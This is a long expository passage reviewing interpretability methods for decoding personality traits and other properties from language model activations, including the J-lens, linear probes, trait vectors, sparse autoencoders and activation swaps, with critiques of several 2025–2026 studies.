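| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" below 58%, then "Mars" and "red" |
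| Tuned lens | "red" from 38% onwards |
| J-lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The J-lens recovered the most concepts in each of the six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small in two sets and substantial in four. The J-lens's developers ran these tests and used only concepts with single-token names, which suit their method. They still found the logit lens useful in later layers. Through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but this matters little to someone looking for an unspoken trait.

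### What a high score means

A high J-lens score means that an activation disposes the model, on average across contexts, to say a word, so the score measures retrievability from the inside. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes such a word as being "on its mind". The calculation supports a narrower claim than that phrase suggests. A high score for "impulsive", for example, doesn't establish that the model attributes impulsiveness to anyone, or that it will say the word in the current conversation. When the researchers added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while Claude read a question about implanted thoughts, Claude named lightning when it reported the thought, but not earlier in its reply.

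Low scores are harder to interpret, because a word can be easy to retrieve with the right question and still score poorly on a lens that averages over all contexts. Suppose the toy's later layer adds the first number to the second only when the text includes a request to describe the person, which happens in one context out of twenty. The average Jacobian then has the rows (1, 0) and (0.05, 1), and the J-lens vector for "impulsive" is (0.05, 1). The lens scores are 0.2 for the impulsive person (0.05 × 2 + 0.1) and 0 for the cautious one, so they barely differ. But when the text includes the request, the model's final scores are 2.1 and −1.9, and it can easily name the trait.

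### Using a property without naming it

In the earlier example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the adjective "unacceptable" while "adjective" was missing from the readout. That example comes from an experiment in which the model read a short passage after being asked either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text, such as its tense. Predicting the word required sensitivity to the same property. The passage was identical in both cases, so any difference between the readouts at its tokens had to come from the question. The researchers counted the tokens at which the property's name was among the top ten words in the readout.

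When the model was instead asked what part of speech would come next in the "unacceptable" passage, words related to "adjective" appeared at three tokens, and the model answered correctly. For a passage set in the past, "past" appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. Passages testing dialect, register, grammatical number and tone gave similar results. The property's name appeared at few or no tokens when the model was asked for the next word, and at several when it was asked to name the property. In every case the predicted word fitted the property. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour".

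The naming question may have led the model to put the property into words, or it may only have made grammatical terms more likely to appear in the readout, since it mentions parts of speech. In another of the researchers' experiments, merely mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to bring it into the readout on most trials. Counting how often wrong answers such as "noun" and "verb" also appear would help to tell the two explanations apart. This uncertainty doesn't affect the finding under the next-word question, where the model used the property but its name was absent from the readout. But that finding rests on six published examples from one model.

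A larger experiment found the same separation for programming language, tense, part of speech and capitalization, using 24 texts for each. The researchers measured the lens score of each property's name and built a linear probe for the property itself, removing the part of the probe that J-lens vectors could account for. Past-tense sentences raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens ranking. Conversely, when the prompt told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose in the lens readout, but the reading from the Python code probe hardly changed.

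The same could happen with a personality trait, although none of these properties is one. If a prompt tells a model to imagine that a rude character is kind, "kind" may appear in the readout even though the model still represents the character's behaviour as rude.

### How much a readout can hold

To estimate how many word directions are active at once, the researchers approximated each activation as a sum of J-lens vectors:

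h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k

Each v is the J-lens vector of one token, and each coefficient c is zero or positive. The J-space is the set of points that such sums can reach when k is small. The researchers increased k until adding another J-lens vector improved the approximation less than adding another random direction would. In the middle layers, the median stopping point was about 25 vectors. Together, these vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random directions did.

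Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the model's answers, so the J-space matters even though it accounts for a small share of the variance. But a short list of words can't describe most of the variance, and that part may also hold information about a trait.

According to Anthropic's summary, the J-space holds "only a few dozen concepts at a time", but 25 active vectors don't necessarily represent 25 separate concepts. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of the listed words were among the readout's top 25. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared somewhere in the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model hadn't yet read. The researchers attribute this to the model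 representing the category, which the lens shows as a collection of its members.

New topics also displace old ones. After eight animals, a single colour word removed most of the animals from the readout. If the same holds for traits, "reckless", "rash" and "impulsive" may all reflect one judgement about Mara, and all three may disappear when the story turns to the weather. A researcher who reads only one position could easily miss them.

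### Reading a trait direction

Researchers can also apply a lens to a trait vector, the direction they get by contrasting activations that show a trait with ones that don't. The readout then describes the direction itself, regardless of what text the model is processing. If the vector for impulsiveness promotes "reckless" and "spontaneous", the contrast has probably captured something relevant. If it promotes exclamation marks, the impulsive examples may just have been written in a more excitable style.

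In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) applied the J-lens to a persona. They studied Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, in 31 languages. In each language, the model answered a set of questions in its default state and while playing various roles. They subtracted the average activation during role-play from the average in the default state to get an "Assistant Axis" for that language.

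The axes pointed in noticeably different directions across languages. The researchers compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web. Two English runs had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili runs had 0.886, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the gap between Swahili and English.

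Yoo and colleagues read each axis in two ways. They ranked all vocabulary tokens by the product of their J-lens vectors with the axis. The words at the assistant end were nouns related to assistance, and Chinese literary terms dominated the other end. They also approximated the axis as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, as in the capacity measurement. The first word chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more.

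Yoo and colleagues conclude that most axes still encode the assistant. "Recommendations" suits a persona that gives advice, but "policies" and "subsidies" could equally reflect the kind of text the model writes by default. None of these words names a trait, so the readout gives a hint about what the contrast captured but can't confirm that the axis represents helpfulness.

Similar readouts can also conceal large differences between directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of a typical concept vector carried only 6–7% of its variance. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have the same J-space part, which makes up 7% of their squared length, and the rest of one is perpendicular to the rest of the other. Their cosine similarity is

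0.07 (shared part) + 0 (remainders) = 0.07

The approximation would give the same words for both vectors, even though they are almost perpendicular. So matching words across languages are compatible with the differences in direction that Yoo and colleagues measured.

### Missing names, empty layers and unclear owners

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly show a trait word that spans several tokens. Claude's readout for a blackmail scenario contained "black", which a reader had to recognize as the start of a longer word. In tests with intermediate concepts whose names were one to four tokens long, the J-lens's success rate fell sharply as the names grew longer.

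The researchers proposed a "template lens" for longer words. They had Claude write passages that lead naturally to a given word, such as "photosynthesis", and stop just before it. They then computed a direction for each of about 12,700 words:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average activation at the end of the passages for the word w, and μ is the average over the passages for all words. Σ describes how activations vary across passages, and inverting it gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. The small term λI keeps the inversion stable. The template lens worked about equally well for names of one to four tokens, but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The researchers also had to choose the words in advance, so anyone looking for "conscientious" would have to include it.

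Some readouts make no sense to a human reader. The researchers could not tell whether these reflect noise, concepts without single-token names, or real content they failed to recognize, and they did not measure how common such readouts are.

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either those layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian is too crude to relate them to the final layer. To investigate without the lens, the researchers replaced a country name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the network's depth, it switched sharply to one country or the other. The model's processing does change at the depth where readouts become meaningful, but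 this doesn't rule out earlier content that the lens can't read.

A readout also has no grammar, so if it contains "anxious", "customer" and "assistant", it doesn't show which of the two is anxious. The word's position may not show this either. In one example, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and added that the pain had gone. At that point in the user's message, the readout of a model trained as an assistant contained "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the readout of the same model before assistant training contained "pain", "now" and "feels". The trained model had apparently begun to assess the situation before its turn to respond. So if "anxious" appears while a model reads a user's message, it could describe the user or the assistant's reaction.

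### A lens and a probe in the same model

Anthropic released code for the J-lens and, with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, a public demonstration on open-weight models. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) applied this code to Minerva-7B, an open-weight model trained mainly on Italian and English. Neither they nor Yoo and colleagues tried to repeat the paired-question experiment or the capacity measurement, so those findings still depend on Anthropic's own tests of Claude models.

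Davide and Collovà first looked for signs that the model recognized risky requests. They wrote 124 pairs of prompts, each with a risky version and a nearly identical safe one, in twelve categories. In 79 pairs the model behaved the same way towards both versions. The researchers then used the lens to compare words that signal compliance with words that signal caution:

margin = highest score of a compliance word − highest score of a caution word

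The researchers averaged this margin over the middle layers and subtracted the safe prompt's value from the risky prompt's. The difference was statistically significant in two of the twelve categories after correction for multiple tests. In those two, the lens detected a distinction that often did not appear in the model's behaviour. The non-significant results in the other ten are weak evidence that the model made no distinction, because each category had only about ten pairs on average and the lens could register only the words on the researchers' lists.

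In comparing a lens with a probe, Davide and Collovà tested whether the model still carries a true fact when it accepts a false one. They presented a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, the model accepted it for 18 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for one to four facts, depending on the wording.

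They then examined 25 cases in which the model repeated the falsehood even though the correct word ranked highly in the lens readout. Removing the false word's direction from the activations in layers 19 to 29 of the model's 32 layers restored the correct answer in 11 cases. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true word's direction restored none. They also trained a linear probe on 640 factual prompts to detect truth. At layer 10 it reached 77% accuracy on new prompts, but removing the probe's direction restored no correct answers.

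Davide and Collovà conclude that information can be decodable without controlling what the model says. That may be true, but the comparison gives it little support because the two directions represent different things. The lens direction represented one false word, so removing it made that word less likely and gave the correct answer a chance to replace it. The probe's direction separated true statements from false ones in general, so removing it took away information about truth, which would not obviously make a model more truthful. The interventions also took place at different depths. A fairer test would train a probe to detect the particular false answer in layers 19 to 29 and remove its direction there.

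The experiment doesn't show an advantage for the J-lens over the logit lens either, since Davide and Collovà credit the recovery to directions from the J-lens or from the unembedding matrix alone. It does show how a lens and a probe differ. The probe required labelled examples and a question chosen in advance, but it could detect a distinction at a depth where lens readouts are mostly noise, at least in Claude. The lens required no labels, but its output was limited to vocabulary words.

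Davide and Collovà classified a fact as "not represented" when the model repeated a falsehood and the correct word was not among the lens's top-ranked words at any middle layer. That label is too strong, because "past" was also missing from Claude's readout while it was correctly continuing a story in the past tense.

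## Detecting traits the model does not name

A lens can miss information that a model uses, so researchers also look for patterns in the activations that need not match any word. They use labelled examples to build linear probes and trait vectors, and a large amount of unlabelled text to train sparse autoencoders.

### From examples to directions

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the label is yes or no, a logistic function turns the sum into a probability:

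p(trait present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activation, w the vector of weights and b a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. For a trait measured on a scale, a linear regression predicts the score as w · h + b. Both methods need labelled examples, and both give the researcher a direction, w, and a prediction for any new activation. The main danger is that the probe can learn anything that predicts the label, even if it isn't the trait. If the impulsive characters in the examples all happen to be young, the probe may detect youth instead of impulsiveness.

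A trait vector requires no training, because it is just the difference between two averages:

v = mean of h (trait shown) − mean of h (trait not shown)

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) used this method to monitor and control a model's character. According to The Decoder, the researchers extracted vectors for "evil", sycophancy and hallucination, and tested the approach on open-weight models including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The model generates the examples. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which follows the same procedure, one instruction is to respond "like a strategic planner" and the opposite instruction is not to plan or outline. The averages cover the tokens of the model's replies. Martorell and Bianchi used similar pairs of instructions to train their wellbeing probes.

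Some replies don't follow the instruction, so *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) adds a filter. GPT-4.1-mini rated each reply from 0 to 100 for altruism, and the researchers kept a pair only if the altruistic reply scored at least 50 and the other scored less. The method is easy to repeat for many traits because it needs little more than a description of the trait and a model that can act it out. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits, with 40 questions for each.

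A trait vector includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of replies. Suppose the first of two numbers in an activation encodes impulsiveness and the second encodes an excitable writing style. The impulsive replies average (2, 3) and the cautious ones (−2, −1), so the trait vector is (4, 4). The point halfway between the averages, (0, 1), scores 4 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, which serves as the threshold. A cautious person who writes excitably, with an activation of (−2, 4), scores 4 × (−2) + 4 × 4 = 8 and is misclassified as impulsive. A trained probe could avoid this mistake if its examples included cautious people who write excitably and impulsive people who write calmly, because style would then be a poor predictor of the label.

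A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

h ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f is much longer than h, but training penalizes the network for using many features at once, so most entries are zero for any given text. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The researcher needs no labels but does need a lot of data. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) put the amount at more than a billion examples per autoencoder.

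The features also come without names. Another language model usually names each one afterwards from texts that activate it, and the name may be wrong. Nobody chooses which concepts the autoencoder finds, so a trait can be missing or spread over several features. The features may also need a lot of sorting. *The Assistant in Disguise* started with 11,755, 31,357 and 26,364 features at three layers of a model and kept 108, 225 and 196. Steering with some of these made the text formal, childlike or gritty in tone. The paper treats them as facets of a speaker's character, but a gritty tone is quite different from a lasting trait.

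### Building an ambition probe

Abdelwahab and colleagues built probes for four concepts, including ambition, in seven open-weight models. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took short passages from books on Project Gutenberg, each one to three sentences long, as templates for sentence structure.
2. They gave GPT-4o a definition of ambition and had it write two new passages from each template, one with ambition and one without. One template led to "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this".
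3. They had GPT-4o label every passage, refining the labelling prompt until it was more than 90% accurate on at least 360 passages that people had labelled. They kept only the pairs whose members received opposite labels, which left 11,854 passages.
4. They ran the passages through Llama-3-8B and recorded the activation at the final token, a vector of 4,096 numbers, at every layer.
5. They trained a probe for each layer on 70% of the passages, set aside 10% for validation, and measured accuracy on the remaining 20%, or about 2,400 passages.

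Accuracy was well above the guessing level of 50% at every layer except the embedding layer, where it was close to 50%. The activation there encodes only the last token, so this result suggests that the final punctuation mark did not give the label away. The researchers also trained probes on compressed activations. Probes with fewer than 80 weights still had good accuracy, which makes it less likely that the full-sized ones succeeded by fitting chance patterns in the training data.

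They then applied the probes to 32-sentence stories in which only the two sentences linking the paragraphs expressed the concept. In their published example, the ambition reading rose above 0.5 as the words began to imply ambition and fell again once the story moved on. Such readings are useful for monitoring what a passage is about. But an ambitious person normally stays ambitious from one paragraph to the next, so a reading that falls this quickly tracks the expression of ambition rather than a character's lasting trait.

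### What random labels can rule out

Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained some probes on random labels and others on activations from random tokens, then tested both on the original passages. They reasoned that a sharp drop in accuracy would show that the real probe relied on information in the activations. But accuracy should drop to about 50% whatever the real probe has learned. Even if it had only learned to recognise the phrase "aim to", random labels would break the connection between that phrase and the label, and accuracy would drop just as much.

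The original version of this check is more demanding. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for properties such as parts of speech. In a control task, every distinct word receives a random label and keeps it in both the training and the test data. A probe can then do well only by learning which word has which label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting measure:

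selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with low selectivity may have succeeded because it can memorize almost anything. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that real words don't have fixed labels as they do in the control task, since "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best strategy for the control task is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) then found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other results suggested the opposite. The mismatch probably arose because activations carry the identity of each word, so success on the control task need not come from the probe's own capacity.

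For a trait, the natural control assigns a random label to each character rather than to each word. If a probe can learn that Mara is an "A" and her brother a "B", and apply this to new passages about them, it can identify individual characters. Its accuracy on impulsiveness may then come from memorising which characters are impulsive. Testing the probe on characters absent from training rules this out.

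Another version shuffles the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used it on probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover a correct answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better than these controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In a trait study, shuffling within each topic would show whether a probe has learned more than that stories about gambling tend to feature impulsive people.

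### Clues in the wording

A probe can also succeed because the text contains trait words. If passages about impulsive people include "reckless", the activations will encode that word, and a probe can detect it even if the model has inferred nothing about character. Cutting trait vocabulary from the test texts removes the most obvious clues. Suh and colleagues did this for their stories. *PersonaManifold* (2026) did it for questions, turning items from personality questionnaires into 40 concrete situations under instructions to avoid the trait's name and psychological jargon. Subtler clues remain, such as the topics and phrases that tend to accompany a trait.

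A researcher can measure how much these clues contribute by training a second classifier on the text alone. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Structured but Silent*, for probes that detect what a user's request requires rather than a personality trait. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world, as a booking does. They trained one probe per label on 1,600 requests, using activations from the last token before the model's reply.

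On 920 new requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B answered all three questions correctly 94.02% of the time. Three classifiers that had access only to the text scored between 83.26% and 85.98%, so most of the accuracy did not depend on Llama's activations. Another 220 requests had misleading wording. One of them mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory, but also states the number that the user wants. On these requests, the probes' accuracy fell to 60.45%, while the text classifiers scored between 35.91% and 38.64%. The activations therefore contained information that these classifiers missed, but the probes also relied considerably on wording.

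A further check is to apply a probe to a kind of text it was not trained on. In an early example, *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained probes on harmless comparisons, such as whether "happy" or "sad" is more positive, then applied them to pairs of nationalities, religions and political views that models decline to compare. In the open-weight model Mistral, the probes rated Europe as more positive than Africa. The probes can't have produced this result by memorizing the words they were trained on. But they may not have detected a preference of Mistral's own, because its activations might reflect how often its training text put a country's name near pleasant words.

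### When a probe does better than the model's answer

Choo and colleagues also asked each model to classify the requests in words. The prompt contained the definitions and four worked examples, an arrangement known as four-shot prompting. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Question about the request | Probe | Four-shot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need outside information? | 97.28% | 78.80% |
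| Does it need processing? | 97.28% | 88.80% |
| Does it change anything? | 99.24% | 98.04% |
| All three correct | 94.02% | 68.04% |

For 29.6% of the requests, the probes were right on all three questions and the model's answer was not. The reverse happened for 3.6%. In the other three models, the gap was about 25 to 38 percentage points.

Choo and colleagues describe the information as "structured but silent". But the 26-point gap in Llama is a poor estimate of how much the model failed to express, because the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt contained four. Some of the labels follow conventions that are hard to guess. For instance, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user obviously means to book one. A word-count classifier with no access to Llama, trained on the same 1,600 requests, scored 83.26%, 15 points above Llama's answers. Much of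 the gap could therefore come from the extra training examples. Fine-tuning the model on the same examples to answer in words would be a fairer comparison.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, also looked for the model's answer in its activations. They gave seven models 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. One probe predicted whether a problem was solvable (knowledge), and another predicted whether the model treated it as solvable (verbalization). Both probes used activations recorded while the model wrote out its reasoning. The researchers scored each probe by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

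The knowledge probes scored 0.655 to 0.872 and the verbalization probes 0.831 to 0.937. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.255 to 0.647. When a prompt hinted that a problem might be unsolvable, the verbalization probe's prediction usually changed far more often than the knowledge probe's. In Gemma 4 31B, one such hint changed only the verbalization probe's prediction in 55.2% of cases and only the knowledge probe's in 8.4%. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception with a milder hint, where the corresponding rates were 18.9% and 17.6%.

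Xiros and colleagues conclude that models represent what they know about solvability separately from what they say about it. The evidence fits this, but parts of it are weaker than they look. The knowledge probe's label is a fact about the problem, which the model may be mistaken about. The verbalization probe reads activations from the same text that determines its label, so it may partly detect sentences in which the model has already given its verdict. The cosine similarities also need a baseline, because even two probes for the same property would not match perfectly if they were trained on different halves of the data. Yoo and colleagues got such a baseline by comparing two English runs.

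The design could be useful for studying traits. A researcher could train one probe to predict whether a character is impulsive and another to predict whether the model calls the character impulsive, then see which probe's output changes when the question changes.

### Big Five directions

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for the Big Five personality traits in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Hamlet and Tony Soprano, and briefly explain each answer. The answers gave each character a score on every trait, and the explanations served as the character's description. They then asked the model ten questions, ranging from describing a difficult decision to naming the primary colours, and told it to respond in line with each description, so the traits belong to personas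 the model adopts.

For each trait and layer, the researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression from these averages to the scores. The resulting directions for different traits were close to perpendicular. To test the directions beyond the questionnaire, the researchers applied them to prompts containing adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of a trait. The directions cleanly separated high-end from low-end prompts, especially in the middle and late layers.

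They also applied singular value decomposition, which Suh and colleagues had used on adjective probabilities, to Llama's activations. The directions of greatest variation were almost perpendicular to the trait directions from the same token. The largest differences between activations evidently concerned something other than the Big Five, so a researcher who relied on those differences would have missed the traits.

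The adjective test matters more than the regression's fit to its own data. Ten items rated from 1 to 5 can add up to only 41 different totals, so each regression used thousands of weights to fit at most 41 averaged activations. It could have matched random scores equally well. But the adjective test is also limited, because it shows that the directions respond to trait vocabulary. A stricter test would remove that vocabulary, using new characters whose traits are revealed only through what they do.

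Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, studied a more limited ability. They gave several models the 60 statements of a Big Five questionnaire and trained probes to predict which of the five traits each statement measures. They trained on 59 statements, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 60. Accuracy was high from about a fifth of the way through the network to the end, in small models as well as larger ones. However, a model can recognise that "I am outgoing" is about extraversion without being extraverted or playing an extraverted character. The test was also fairly easy, because the questionnaire has 15 narrower facets with four statements each, so the training set always included three similar statements from the same facet as the test statement. Leaving out a whole facet at a time would be a harder test.

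The researchers searched for individual neurons that were more active for statements about one trait than for the rest, and forced the most selective ones to extreme values. For some traits, this made the probe switch to the intended trait in more than 80% of trials. The same kind of intervention shifted the trait the model named by up to about 50%, and sometimes promoted a third trait instead. The probe's figure is high partly because the researchers changed the activations at the layer where the probe was most accurate. The weaker effect on the model's answer is better evidence of how much these neurons control what it reports.

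### Exaggerated links between traits

People who score high on one trait tend to score high on certain others, and a model that imitates a person has to reproduce these links. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model does this, using questionnaires from 272 Taiwanese students. They gave the model one student's answers to one questionnaire, such as a loneliness scale, and asked it to answer six others as that student would. They then calculated the correlations between 16 subscales in the model's answers and compared them with the correlations in the students' answers.

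The slope of this comparison shows whether a model exaggerates. With a slope of 1.5, two human correlations that differ by 0.2 correspond to model correlations that differ by 0.3. Hsu and colleagues measured the slope once from the model's answers and once from a probe. The probe was a ridge regression, a linear regression that discourages large weights, and it predicted the students' responses from the activation just before the model answered. Some of the results were:

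| Model | Slope from probe | Slope from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B Base | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 1.77 | 1.53 |

Across nine models, the probe slopes ranged from 1.38 to 1.77 and the behavioural slopes from 0.52 to 1.53. All the models seem to exaggerate internally to a similar extent, and the smaller ones seem to fail to express it in their behaviour. The probes found real information about individual students, because when the researchers shuffled the activations for Llama 8B Instruct, the slope fell from 1.70 to 0.25.

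However, a probe can exaggerate correlations by itself. Suppose sociability and life satisfaction have a correlation of 0.3 among students, but a probe can detect only how cheerful a student's answers are. Its predictions for both traits will rise and fall with cheerfulness and correlate perfectly. Hsu and colleagues checked for this by running their procedure on artificial data with the students' true correlations built in. The slope was about 1.05 with little noise and about 1.5 with a lot of noise.

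They then estimated this inflation for each model and subtracted it from the probe slope. The corrected slopes ranged from −0.09 to 0.66, a spread of 0.75. The spread was 0.39 before the correction and 1.01 for the behavioural slopes. The correction is rough because it relies on a noise estimate from a different analysis, but it removes much of the contrast between steady internal exaggeration and variable behaviour.

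Rounding also complicates the comparison, because a model has to choose a whole number on the questionnaire, while the probe can predict 3.4. When the researchers rounded the probe's predictions too, the average slope dropped from 1.60 to 0.71, which is below the behavioural average of 1.01. So the size and even the direction of the gap depend on how the researcher scores the model's answers and the probe's predictions. The study supports the claim that models carry information linking one questionnaire to another, but it doesn't establish that they exaggerate these links internally and then tone them down.

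Hsu and colleagues also extracted a trait vector for each subscale, by setting its items to the highest or lowest answer in the prompt and randomizing everything else. They tested whether subscales that correlate in people have vectors pointing in similar directions. The correlation between the human and vector similarities was 0.66 in Qwen 14B Instruct but only 0.13 in the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Yet the two models had nearly the same probe slopes. Someone who used only trait vectors might have concluded that the base model lacked this information, so a negative result from one method needs checking with another.

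### The same trait under another persona

Some practitioners call a model's activations the ground truth because its words can omit or misstate things. They are right in the sense that the last activation and the unembedding matrix fix the probability of every next token. But a trait reading also depends on a vector that researchers derived from particular texts, and that vector may not suit other texts.

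Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted them again after prompting the model to adopt other personas, and found that the vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, changed materially with the persona. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and how steering changed behaviour.

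A vector for a trait in one persona can understate that trait in another. Suppose the direction for assertiveness is (1, 0) in the default persona and (0.5, 0.87) when the model plays a ship's captain. An assertiveness of 4 in the captain persona produces the activation (2, 3.48). The default vector gives a reading of 2, while the captain's own vector gives about 4. A researcher with only the default vector would report half the captain's actual assertiveness and could not detect the mistake from the activations.

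This matters most for monitoring, where the worrying cases are models that have drifted from their usual character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extracted directions for many character types in several models and identified a main axis that tracks the extent to which a model is operating as its default assistant. A model's position on this axis could serve as a warning sign, because a trait reading taken far from the default deserves less trust. Extracting vectors under many personas, as Frising and Balcells did with the 406 characters, might also help, but only if one direction fits all the personas reasonably well. *PersonaManifold* argues that persona representations are curved. If so, no single straight direction would fit everywhere.

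A researcher also cannot tell from activations alone which vector is right for the captain. To find out, the researcher has to collect replies from the captain persona and judge which are assertive, either by reading them or by using another model's ratings. Trait vectors are therefore calibrated against behaviour from the start. They can reveal a trait that the model doesn't name, but only to the extent that the calibration still holds in that case.

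## Testing whether a decoded trait drives the report

Even if a probe detects Mara's impulsiveness in a model's activations and the model calls her impulsive when asked, the information the probe reads may not have produced the answer. The model might work out its answer directly from the sentence about booking flights on a whim, while nothing later in the network uses the direction the probe found. To test this, researchers change the decoded information inside the model and see whether the report changes too.

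### Represented and used information

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a representation contains from information that later computations use. One of their examples is human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require.

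Suppose two numbers in an activation are both +2 when a character is impulsive and −2 when the character is cautious, but later layers use only the second. A probe on either number will be perfectly accurate, so probe accuracy can't show which one the model uses. Setting each number to zero separately can show this. The model's answer stays the same when the first is set to zero, but setting the second to zero removes the information the answer depends on.

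Hu and colleagues also warn that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to it causes only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits, which can later work without the region. Similarly, when researchers disable some of the components that carry information between token positions in a language model, later components can partly compensate. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using the information. It is more informative to predict which answers should change, what they should change to, and which should stay the same.

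### How to change one component

For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, injection (another name for steering) at a chosen strength α and ablation give these results:

injection: h + αv

ablation: h − (h · v)v

A swap exchanges the amounts of two directions and leaves everything else in place. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this formula:

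c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V is a table with the two directions as its columns, c holds the amount of each direction in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which corrects for any overlap between the directions.

For example, suppose the direction for "impulsive" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "cautious" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.3, 0.4, 7). Dot products give 3.3 for "impulsive" and 2.3 for "cautious", but the second figure is high mainly because the two directions overlap. The pseudoinverse gives the actual amount of each direction in the activation, 3 and 0.5. Swapping these amounts changes the activation to (2.3, 2.4, 7). The third number stays the same because both directions are zero there.

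A swap tests a more specific prediction than ablation does. If ablating "impulsive" makes the model stop calling Mara impulsive, the cause may be general damage. But damage is an unlikely explanation if swapping "impulsive" for "cautious" makes the model call her cautious.

Clamping helps trace the route of an effect. The researcher changes one part of the activation while holding another at the value it had in an undisturbed run. If the effect disappears, it must have passed through the clamped part.

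### Splitting a concept in two

The Anthropic researchers first applied swaps to a simple report, in which they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. The model named soccer, but it named rugby when they swapped the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every token position. They repeated this in fourteen categories, choosing replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers. The swap brought the replacement into the top five answers on 88% of trials.

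The J-lens vector for "Soccer" may not be the model's whole representation of soccer. To get a broader representation, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this concept vector with 16 J-lens vectors. This approximation, the J-space part, accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They swapped the J-space part and the remainder separately, after scaling all the changes to the same size.

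| What the researchers swapped | New word in the top five |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
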